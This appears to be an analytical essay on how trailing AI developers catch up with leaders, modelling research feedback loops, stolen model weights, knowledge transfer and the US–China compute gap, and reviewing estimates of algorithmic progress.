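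Josephson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter based on a separate project at the University of Chicago. Josephson's team called a technique compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, until a model is large. They tested several techniques on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent ones together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The team estimated from the literature that the Transformer's gain is 10 to 50 times at large scale, and Josephson guesses that compute-dependent techniques account for perhaps 99% of all the gains so far.

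Josephson's main example of a model trained on limited hardware is DeepSeek-V3, the base model from which DeepSeek later made R1. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, while Meta used about 31 million on more powerful H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson attributes the lower figure to three techniques: DeepSeek's memory-saving MLA, a model divided into specialised sub-networks, and mixed-precision arithmetic. He considers the most important of these compute-dependent.

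This classification is uncertain, because Josephson's team lacked the compute for a full version of specialised sub-networks and so didn't test them, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the same technique as a constant twofold gain. But if Josephson is right, DeepSeek is evidence that a follower can develop and use compute-dependent techniques with about a tenth of a large rival's chip time. A tenth of Meta's training run is still very large, so the need for scale may exclude universities and small companies but not a well-funded follower.

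A technique can also fail to help a follower for reasons unrelated to size. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) mentions innovations that suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and agent software. A follower that stole one of these might have to redesign much of it before it was useful.

### Whether research labour can replace experiments

Automated researchers could give both the leader and the follower far more research labour. If extra labour can replace experiments, a follower with few chips could compensate by designing each experiment more carefully and learning more from the results. Otherwise, most of the extra labour will be wasted.

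Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. The table shows how research output changes from a starting value of 1 when labour increases and experimental compute stays the same, using a standard formula that weights the two equally.

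| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.61, a million automated researchers would at most triple the output of a developer that got no more compute for experiments. The 0.61 figure is only an illustration here, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it to describe how easily one kind of research task can replace another.

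In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone yet knows how human researchers, AI systems and experimental compute combine, because the answer depends on how much extra intelligence helps and how AI systems differ from people. Historical data help little, because staff and compute have grown together and it is hard to tell which one produced the progress. The paper cites estimates that leading developers' staff grew two- to threefold a year while the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold.

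One argument that labour can substitute for compute is that good researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, argues that they can extrapolate from small models to large ones. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers can now afford runs at the frontier. Labour can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an agent doubles the speed of the training code, the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

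Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outside researchers can get. If the most valuable techniques look useless in small models, researchers can't reliably identify them by thinking carefully about small models. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about discovery.

Spending patterns seem to give Josephson only limited support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other research. This shows that experiments are valuable, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a million more researchers. A company with plenty of money and few top researchers would run many experiments even if more researchers could make some of those experiments unnecessary.

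Recent estimates of how strong the research loop is don't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate even with no added compute or staff if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. The 9% could be too high for research as a whole, because engineers who report working faster may not count the time they spend waiting for experiments.

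Tadepalli's result is more favourable, and progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations with compute and staff held fixed. But his model covers only AI systems replacing human research labour and explicitly leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. The true chance of acceleration would be lower if such shortages matter, and probably much lower if experiments are very hard to replace.

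A follower would be at a disadvantage if experiments were hard to replace. Automated researchers could make it almost as skilled as the leader, and most of the remaining difference between them would then be in compute. Anthropic already describes China's developers as having "world-class talent" but too little compute, though it has an interest in that view because it lobbies for tighter export controls.

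### Experiments that a follower can skip

Rediscovery might need fewer experiments than discovery, which would make a follower depend less on compute than a leader. In the earlier example with large-scale checks, the leader used 330 units, and a follower that knew which techniques worked used 120.

This kind of knowledge should save the most with compute-dependent techniques. For example, multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which seldom run short of memory, so its benefits weren't obvious. Developers later used it in large models such as Google's PaLM. A developer with only its own small tests might have rejected the technique, but one that knew about PaLM had good reason to ignore a disappointing small test and go straight to a larger one.

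The follower still has to run that bigger test and then train a model. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that knew how to copy every innovation on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The leader would keep improving in the meantime. More chips or more efficient training code might shorten that wait, but better information can't.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives evidence that two followers, MiniMax and Zhipu, still spend more on experiments than on final training runs. It uses the accounts that both companies published before going public. The same pattern holds at OpenAI, despite major differences in scale.

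The accounts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the compute outside final training runs includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as tests of techniques. A follower could also devote the same share of its compute to experiments as the leader while using a tenth as much compute for both experiments and final runs. The figures are therefore evidence against the idea that followers can copy techniques with almost no experiments, but they are consistent with followers needing much less compute for each technique.

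A follower may need much less compute than the leader did for the same techniques and still take longer, because it has less compute available. A follower that uses 120 units of compute where the leader used 330 needs only 36% as much. But if it has a tenth of the leader's compute, and compute alone sets the pace, it takes 3.6 times as long as the leader did.

### The American and Chinese compute gap

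The best public figures on followers' compute are for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, a ratio of about 7 to 1. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 times. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the true gap between developers could differ from both, because a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it.

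Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling gives another way to judge the size of the gap. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that converts all AI chips into Nvidia's H100) smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It says the median would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

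| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

OpenAI alone was therefore using nearly as much compute as all of China had, and many companies have to share China's. The American figures include the compute used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. The American and Chinese figures both have wide margins of error.

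The gap between individual companies can be larger than the gap between countries. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Its total compute spending was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined. MiniMax and Zhipu aren't typical of all Chinese developers, since ByteDance and Alibaba are far richer.

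Renting makes the national figures less reliable. American rules restrict the sale of the best chips to China but generally allow Chinese companies to rent them abroad. Epoch AI leaves rented compute out of its smuggling estimate. According to 80,000 Hours, Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. A follower's access to compute can therefore depend as much on a foreign government's rules about cloud services as on its own country's chip factories.

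Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Distillation makes up for part of the shortage. 80,000 Hours reports that the Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, estimates that distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would. With an American advantage of 7 to 16 times, that would still leave Chinese developers with the equivalent of a twofold to fourfold shortage to make up by other means.

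## The follower's research loop with catch-up included

In the catch-up equation, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, g, to its growth each year, and the leader's growth rate is also fixed. Neither assumption suits automated researchers, because every technique a developer finds can make its next researchers more productive. Both numbers have to be calculated from the research loop, which may speed up the leader more than the follower.

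### The loop equation

The usual starting point is Jones's equation for the output of new techniques. Dividing it by the stock of techniques, A, gives a growth rate:

growth of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is again research labour and λ allows for duplicated work, while k sets how productive the labour is. The exponent β, which equals 1 − φ in Jones's version, measures how much harder it gets to sustain a given percentage growth rate as the stock rises. If β is 0.5, a developer with four times another's stock and the same labour grows its stock at half the percentage rate.

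A developer whose researchers are all AI systems has as much research labour as its chips can supply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore replaces labour with compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. Let C be the compute that runs automated researchers, and let Q be the amount of research a model does per unit of compute. Then

growth of A = k × (C × Q)^λ × A^(−β)

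Ord uses a single letter for both Q and A, since a developer normally builds its automated researchers with its own techniques. A follower may be running someone else's model, so it helps to use separate letters here.

For home-built researchers, the simplest assumption is Q = A, so that doubling the stock of techniques doubles the research each chip can do. The equation becomes

growth of A = k × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

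A larger stock now makes the researchers better, which raises growth through λ, but it also leaves harder ideas to find, which lowers growth through β. If λ is larger than β, growth rises with the stock.

If a leader and a follower have equal compute and no transfer between them, the follower grows faster when λ is below β, because it has easier ideas left and they more than make up for its weaker researchers. When λ is above β, the leader grows faster. Suppose the leader has four times the follower's stock of techniques. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the leader grows at 0.87k and the follower at 1.00k. With the exponents swapped, the leader grows at 1.15k and the follower still at 1.00k. Even a fourfold difference in techniques makes only a modest difference to growth when λ and β are close.

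The equation treats the quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that in such models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe. A follower may be unable to make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it, so the equation could understate both the leader's advantage and the value of a stolen model.

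### Estimates of λ/β

Chan and colleagues call λ/β the "returns to research effort". When AI systems do all the research and compute is fixed, progress speeds up by itself if this ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The same threshold therefore determines whether the leader accelerates and whether it grows faster than a follower with equal compute.

Researchers estimate the ratio from past growth rates. If labour and efficiency have both grown at constant rates, the extra labour must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labour. Tadepalli puts the growth of AI efficiency at 0.92 a year and the growth of research staff at 0.86, which gives 1.07. By this estimate, each doubling of cumulative research has made AI about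 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the loop.

Tadepalli also collects estimates from Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
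| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4, with no central value. Most of the central values favour the leader, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

These figures probably overstate the loop's strength, because some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. If they do, Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

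A follower should also hesitate to apply a historical ratio to itself. Over the years these estimates cover, developers learned a great deal from one another's papers and employees. A developer working alone might find it harder to discover new techniques than the whole field did. And because the value of many techniques depends on scale, the follower may not have the same easy ideas available that the leader once had.

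The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than their ratio. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper, for illustration only. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the output, whereas duplicated work would push λ below 1. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1, and in Tadepalli's model the historical data identify only the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues add that the strength of the loop could change over time. A leader could pull away and then slow down as some input ran short, giving a follower time to close the gap.

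### A follower that runs the leader's model

A follower that steals or downloads the leader's model gets the leader's Q but keeps its own, smaller A, so it has the better researchers and still has the easier ideas left to find.

This example uses illustrative values, not estimates. λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so λ/β is 1.2. The leader's stock of techniques is 4, the follower's is 1, and compute is measured relative to the leader's.

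| Developer | Model doing the research | Compute | Growth of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Its own | 1 | 1.15k |
| Follower | Its own | 1 | 1.00k |
| Follower | The leader's | 1 | 2.30k |
| Follower | Its own | 0.1 | 0.25k |
| Follower | The leader's | 0.1 | 0.58k |
| Follower | The leader's | 0.31 | 1.15k |

With equal compute, the stolen model more than doubles the follower's growth, from 1.00k to 2.30k. The follower now grows twice as fast as the leader with the same model and the same number of chips, entirely because its remaining ideas are easier.

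With a tenth of the compute, the stolen model still multiplies the follower's growth by 2.3, but the follower then grows at only half the leader's rate. To match that rate, the follower needs about 31% of the leader's compute. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the stocks and on λ/β. It would be 19% with the chess estimate of λ/β (0.83) and 48% with the language-model estimate (1.89). A higher λ/β makes good researchers more valuable but also makes a shortage of chips more damaging.

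The advantage shrinks for two reasons. As the follower adds techniques, it uses up the easy ones, and the A^(−β) in the equation falls. The stolen model also stays the same while the leader builds better ones. The next table shows the equal-compute case over three years, with k set to 0.5 a year and compute held constant. The follower uses the stolen model until it can build one as good.

| Years since the theft | Leader's stock | Leader's growth | Follower's stock | Follower's growth | Ratio of stocks |
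|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 0.65 | 4.6 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 0.69 | 8.5 | 0.62 | 3.1 |

The follower grows faster than the leader for about 17 months. After 21 months its own stock reaches 4, the leader's level on the day of the theft, and the stolen model is no better than what the follower can build itself. Reaching that level without the theft would have taken 31 months, so the stolen model gives the follower a one-time saving of ten months. The follower is still much better off, because after three years the leader has 3.1 times its stock instead of 5.2 times.

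A follower that stole each new model as the leader finished it would keep its advantage. If it had equal compute, it would grow faster than the leader for as long as any gap remained. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still would not catch up. Its growth would match the leader's only once the leader's stock was about 16 times its own, because only then would its remaining ideas be easy enough to find to make up for having less compute.

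The gap between the leading developers today also seems to be smaller than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that average pace, a fourfold gap takes about 18 months to open, and a six-month lag corresponds to a gap of 1.6 times. A follower six months behind would grow about a third faster with the leader's model, and it would need roughly two thirds of the leader's compute to match the leader's growth. Followers closer to the leader therefore gain less from having the leader's model do their research.

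All these figures assume a technique that makes training more efficient improves the researcher by the same factor. They also assume the follower can't improve the stolen model. The follower probably could, since it might find ways to run the model more efficiently or train it further on its own research problems. The model would then become outdated more slowly than the table suggests.

### Adding transfer

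So far the follower has had two sources of speed: easier remaining ideas and, in the stolen-model case, better researchers. Transfer is the third. Adding the more cautious, logistic version of the adoption term gives

follower's growth = k × (C × Q)^λ × A^(−β) + c × (1 − A/T)

where T is again the leader's stock and c is the speed of adoption. Take the follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and let k be 0.5. The leader grows at 0.57 a year. The follower's own research supplies 0.13 with its own model and 0.29 with the stolen one. To keep up, it needs a speed of adoption of about 0.60 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. So a stolen model can replace about a third of the transfer that such a follower would otherwise need, and more if it also raises c.

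The three sources don't simply add up over time. Each technique the follower adopts increases A, which leaves its own researchers with harder ideas to find but also improves the next model they build. The techniques that reach the follower most easily may also be the ones it could have rediscovered with the least effort.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines a follower's own research and transfer in one model and calculates how long the follower takes to catch up with a leader that stops. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied this case to find out how long rival countries could trust an agreement to pause AI development. Gan's capability index is 0 when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering and 1 when they surpass human scientists in every field.

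In the simplest version, the follower's own research moves it forward at a constant speed, a. Transfer closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, G, each month:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. Adding the constant a/δ to the gap makes the solution easier to see, because the sum G + a/δ then shrinks at the constant rate δ. It starts at G₀ + a/δ, where G₀ is the gap on the day of the halt, and the follower catches up when it has fallen to a/δ. Dividing the starting value by the final one gives 1 + δG₀/a. Gan writes u for δG₀/a, which is the speed from transfer divided by the speed from own research at the moment of the halt. A quantity shrinking at rate δ takes

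catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

to fall by a factor of 1 + u.

This time is always longer than the follower's original lag if transfer contributes anything. Suppose the follower was six months behind and keeping pace, and needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. Then u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month. The table shows the follower's progress as a percentage of the original gap.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap remaining | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from transfer |
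|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59% | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31% | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0% | 3.4 | 0.0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first half of the year. By the end it relies almost entirely on its own research, which alone would have taken about 30 months to close the gap.

### Gan's calibration

In Gan's full model, compute doubles every six months and research speeds up as models improve. The calibrated follower is six months behind, closes 10.6% of the gap each month through transfer, and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Transfer accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

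The 81% is an implication of the model rather than a measurement, as Gan says. Gan took the lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and solved for the amount of transfer that would make them consistent. The forecasters gave a lag of four to eight months. In the simpler model, transfer's share is 94% with a four-month lag, 80% with six months and 58% with eight. Increasing the time between the two capability milestones from 18 months to 36 hardly changes the result (82%), but that test keeps the same lag and catch-up time.

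Gan also varies the balance between the follower's own research and transfer while keeping the lag at six months. The second column shows what share of the leader's compute the follower would need to reach its research speed, using Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace.

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Transfer's share of initial progress | Months to catch a halted leader |
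|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (calibration) | 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 0.27 | About 7% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 0.42 | About 18% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 0.71 | 50% | None | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | 100% | None | 4.4 |

The last follower has the leader's compute and receives no transfer. It catches up in 4.4 months, less than its lag, because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage of research. The calibrated follower receives a lot of transfer and takes nearly three times as long to catch up. A fast follower that depends on the leader for most of its progress is therefore in a weaker position than an equally fast one that does its own research, at least if the leader stops or stops leaking.

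The 1.7% looks low if the follower represents China. Published estimates of the American advantage in compute run from about 7 to 16 times, which would leave Chinese developers with roughly 6 to 14% of the leader's compute. Interpolation would then put the catch-up time at about eight to nine and a half months and transfer's share well below 81%. The calibration could still be right if Chinese developers use their chips much less productively, or if national totals are a poor guide to the compute of the leading companies.

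A more serious limitation for this subject is that δ doesn't depend on the follower's skill. Gan's follower closes 10.6% of the gap a month whether it has a thousand human engineers or a million automated ones. In Nelson and Phelps's model, by contrast, the speed of adoption rises with education. If automated researchers make it easier to understand a rumour, rewrite stolen code or reproduce a paper, δ should rise, and Gan's 12 months would be too long.

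In the simple version of the model, doubling δ cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. Doubling the follower's own research has almost the same effect, and doubling both cuts the time to 6 months. Faster adoption helped much more than better research in the earlier example because that follower only had to halve the ratio between the stocks. But a follower that closes the gap completely also goes through a final stretch where it has almost nothing left to adopt. Gan's full model gives similar results for policies that slow the follower. Halving transfer lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

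Gan's follower also does its research with its own model. In the calibration, research at the top of the index is ten times as fast as at the bottom, and a six-month lag at the start amounts to only 0.06 on the index. This implies that using the leader's model would speed up the follower's own research by about 14%. Own research supplies less than a fifth of the follower's progress, so its total speed would rise by less than 3%. As long as δ stays fixed, stealing the model hardly matters at this stage. It matters far more later, when the same lag corresponds to a much larger difference in capability.

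### A constant lag and a widening gap

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if progress were gradual and many projects took part. By a "soft takeoff" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. (Daniel Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, the source of Gan's targets.)

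In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project chooses whether to publish its innovations or hoard them, and it can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard can use the most innovations, even if the rest of the world produces far more. If innovations also speed up research, as they do in the research loop, this project adds to its hoard fastest and its lead grows. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, held for a few years, could be decisive.

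He later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them keeps growing, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If both accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, the first car is 18 metres ahead when the second starts, and 138 metres ahead ten seconds later.

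The loop equation gives the same result when the follower builds its own researchers, both sides have equal and constant compute, and there is no transfer. The follower's growth then depends only on its own stock, so when it reaches a level the leader once had, it grows as the leader did then and follows the same path at a fixed delay. This holds for any λ and β, which determine only whether the ratio between the stocks widens or narrows. In the stolen-model example, the lag stays at 21 months once the follower goes back to building its own researchers, while the ratio starts to widen.

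Someone replying to Kokotajlo's review asked what would happen if ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo answered that he had not modelled this but thought it probably didn't strongly contradict his argument. The loop equation supports his answer, at least for the lag.

In Gan's scenario, a rival can fall further behind in capability even if its lag in months stays constant. The leader moves from 0 to 1 on the capability index in 18 months, but covers the second half of that range in the last three. The table adds a hypothetical rival that stays six months behind on the same path. The last column shows how much faster research goes with the leader's model than with the rival's, for the same compute.

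| Month | Leader | Rival | Gap | Speed-up from using the leader's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.6 times |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 5.1 times |

The lag stays constant, but the capability gap grows about twelvefold. At the start, the two developers' systems would be hard to tell apart. By the end, the leader's system surpasses human scientists in every field, while the follower's is less than a third of the way there. Stealing the leader's weights becomes more valuable as the gap grows, so the leader would have the most reason to guard them late in the process.

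Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if λ/β stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back. Six months at that pace would bring as much progress as five years at today's. Ord lists the widening gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind among the dangers of the loop, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

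Ord also identifies a possible limit. Each cycle of the loop takes time, because somebody has to train each new model before it can start improving the next. Ord calls this the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If training a new generation takes three months, a follower six months behind is two generations behind, however fast progress looks on a chart. The capability gap then depends on how much better each generation is than the last.

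Kokotajlo argues that progress shared by both developers would shrink the lag itself. Suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which helps both developers equally. If the field produces 100 ideas a year, a hoard of 100 secret ideas is worth a year's lead. If the field speeds up tenfold, the same hoard is worth about five weeks. Kokotajlo concluded that this works strongly against a decisive lead when many projects contribute to progress.

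Growth in compute can have the same effect. If two developers' chips multiply on the same schedule, both speed up at the same time, and the follower then has more compute for the research the leader has already done. In Gan's model, if both countries pause for a year while their chips multiply, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6, even though the gap hasn't changed. After a two-year pause, it falls to 5.7 months.

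A follower's lag should therefore shrink if outside forces speed up the leader and the follower together, and stay the same if each speeds up only as it improves its own automated researchers. Automated research probably moves the leaders towards the second case, since more of their progress comes from private models and less from published work.

In another reply to the review, a commenter asked whether military dominance would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said that it might and called his model "a bit janky". Both measures are useful to a developer choosing what to research next. The lag shows how long the developer will take to reach the leader's present position if it repeats the leader's path, while the gap shows how much it would gain from a theft and how many techniques it has left to adopt.

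In 2019 Kokotajlo also argued that leaks and spying would speed up much less than AI research, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A reply to the review made a similar point, and Kokotajlo agreed, though he was not sure that slow leaks would keep the leader's lag from shrinking. Gan makes the same assumption by fixing δ. The assumption is less convincing for a follower that can distil a new model within a day of its release and have automated researchers read stolen code.

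Whether transfer speeds up along with research could make a very large difference. Suppose both developers' own research becomes ten times as fast. If transfer still closes the same share of the gap each month, then in Gan's simple model the gap settles at ten times its previous width and the lag stays about the same. If transfer also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays as it was and the lag falls to a tenth of its previous length.

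## How fast trailing AI developers have caught up so far

Gan's calibration assumes a follower six months behind the leader. Release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute give some idea of how realistic that gap is, and of how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has it. Published estimates of "algorithmic progress" differ enormously, partly because the term is used for two different rates.

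### Matching a capability and advancing the frontier

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. If one developer trains a model with 100 units of compute and a year later another trains an equally good one with 10, the catch-up rate is 10 times a year.

The frontier rate is how fast better techniques improve the most capable models, not counting gains from extra compute. In the catch-up equation, it is the growth of the leader's stock, T. It is hard to measure because nobody has tested how much compute the leader's old methods would have needed to produce its new model. Researchers usually estimate this by training a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

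The catch-up rate could easily be higher than the frontier rate, because a developer matching an existing model can train on its outputs and knows that the goal is achievable. If so, anyone who mistook the catch-up rate for the frontier rate would greatly overestimate how strong the leader's research loop is.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the catch-up rate, which is how fast the minimum training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) The study combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), it picks out every model that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.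 The slope of a line fitted through those models gives the rate.

The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. The median fall in compute across the levels was 16-fold per year. An average weighted toward levels with more data was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the study. At these rates, the compute needed to match a model halves every two to three months. After also considering other evidence, MIRI's researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

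The standard estimate had been about 3-fold a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. It covered 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate also includes gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason, but mostly leaves out the compute used in those stages. MIRI argues that those stages used under a tenth of the total compute for most of the models it studied.

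Two Alibaba models illustrate the higher figures. Alibaba used about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Qwen2.5-72B. Seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ operations to train. That is an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to at least 46-fold a year.

### Shah's objections and a forecast

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, first objected that two models drove MIRI's result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so it was unusually easy for later models to match them with less compute. When MIRI's researcher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that he had been wrong but still thought it significant that removing what was probably just one influential model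 could change the average that much.

He also complained that the results varied widely between levels, from about 2-fold a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold at 45. MIRI's researcher agreed that this made the exact figure unreliable but pointed out that even the low results were mostly above 3-fold a year.

Shah's other objections still stand. Developers may tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and benchmark questions may leak into newer training data, although he doubted that leaks mattered much. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the cost from training to use. Running the index on Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older Qwen model, mainly because the newer one writes seven times as much. MIRI's researcher thinks such costs are too small to matter for the most dangerous uses. They would matter, though, to a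 trailing developer that wants to run a large automated workforce on few chips.

By the end of the exchange, Shah and MIRI agreed that 3-fold was too low, and each made a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. Shah predicted that by 29 September 2026 the lowest training compute of any model scoring 65 would be about 3 × 10²³ operations, with an 80% range from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. MIRI's central forecast was 1.9 × 10²³. These are reductions of about 13-fold and 20-fold, which are close given how much the two had disagreed about the method.

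The forecast's date has passed, but the forecast can't be checked against the current index, because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests and scores are now much lower. In June 2026 the highest score of any model was only 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). A model that scores 65 on the new version would be far better than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index can serve as a rough substitute. DeepSeek-V3.2, the December 2025 successor to the experimental version, scores 146.5. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scores 144.9, which is well within the margin of error. Like Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-30B-A3B, it uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. If Alibaba trained both models with the same amount of compute, Qwen 3.5 Flash took about a fifth as much as DeepSeek-V3.2. That fraction would fall within both forecasters' ranges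 seven months early, though well above both central figures. But Alibaba may have used several times more compute, so this comparison supports the forecasts only weakly.

### Slower estimates

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for software progress across all stages of training, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimates it collected for pre-training alone run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Some are calculated as if every developer's software were equally good on a given date. This assumption fits poorly in a study of followers, which by definition have fewer good techniques, and one critic calculated that dropping it could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

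The newsletter also argues that techniques alone are unlikely to explain such fast progress. If they had improved efficiency 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to believe because the two architectures are fairly similar. Better training data, including data generated by other models, probably explains much of the difference. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The catch-up rate may therefore depend largely on how much later models learn from earlier ones.

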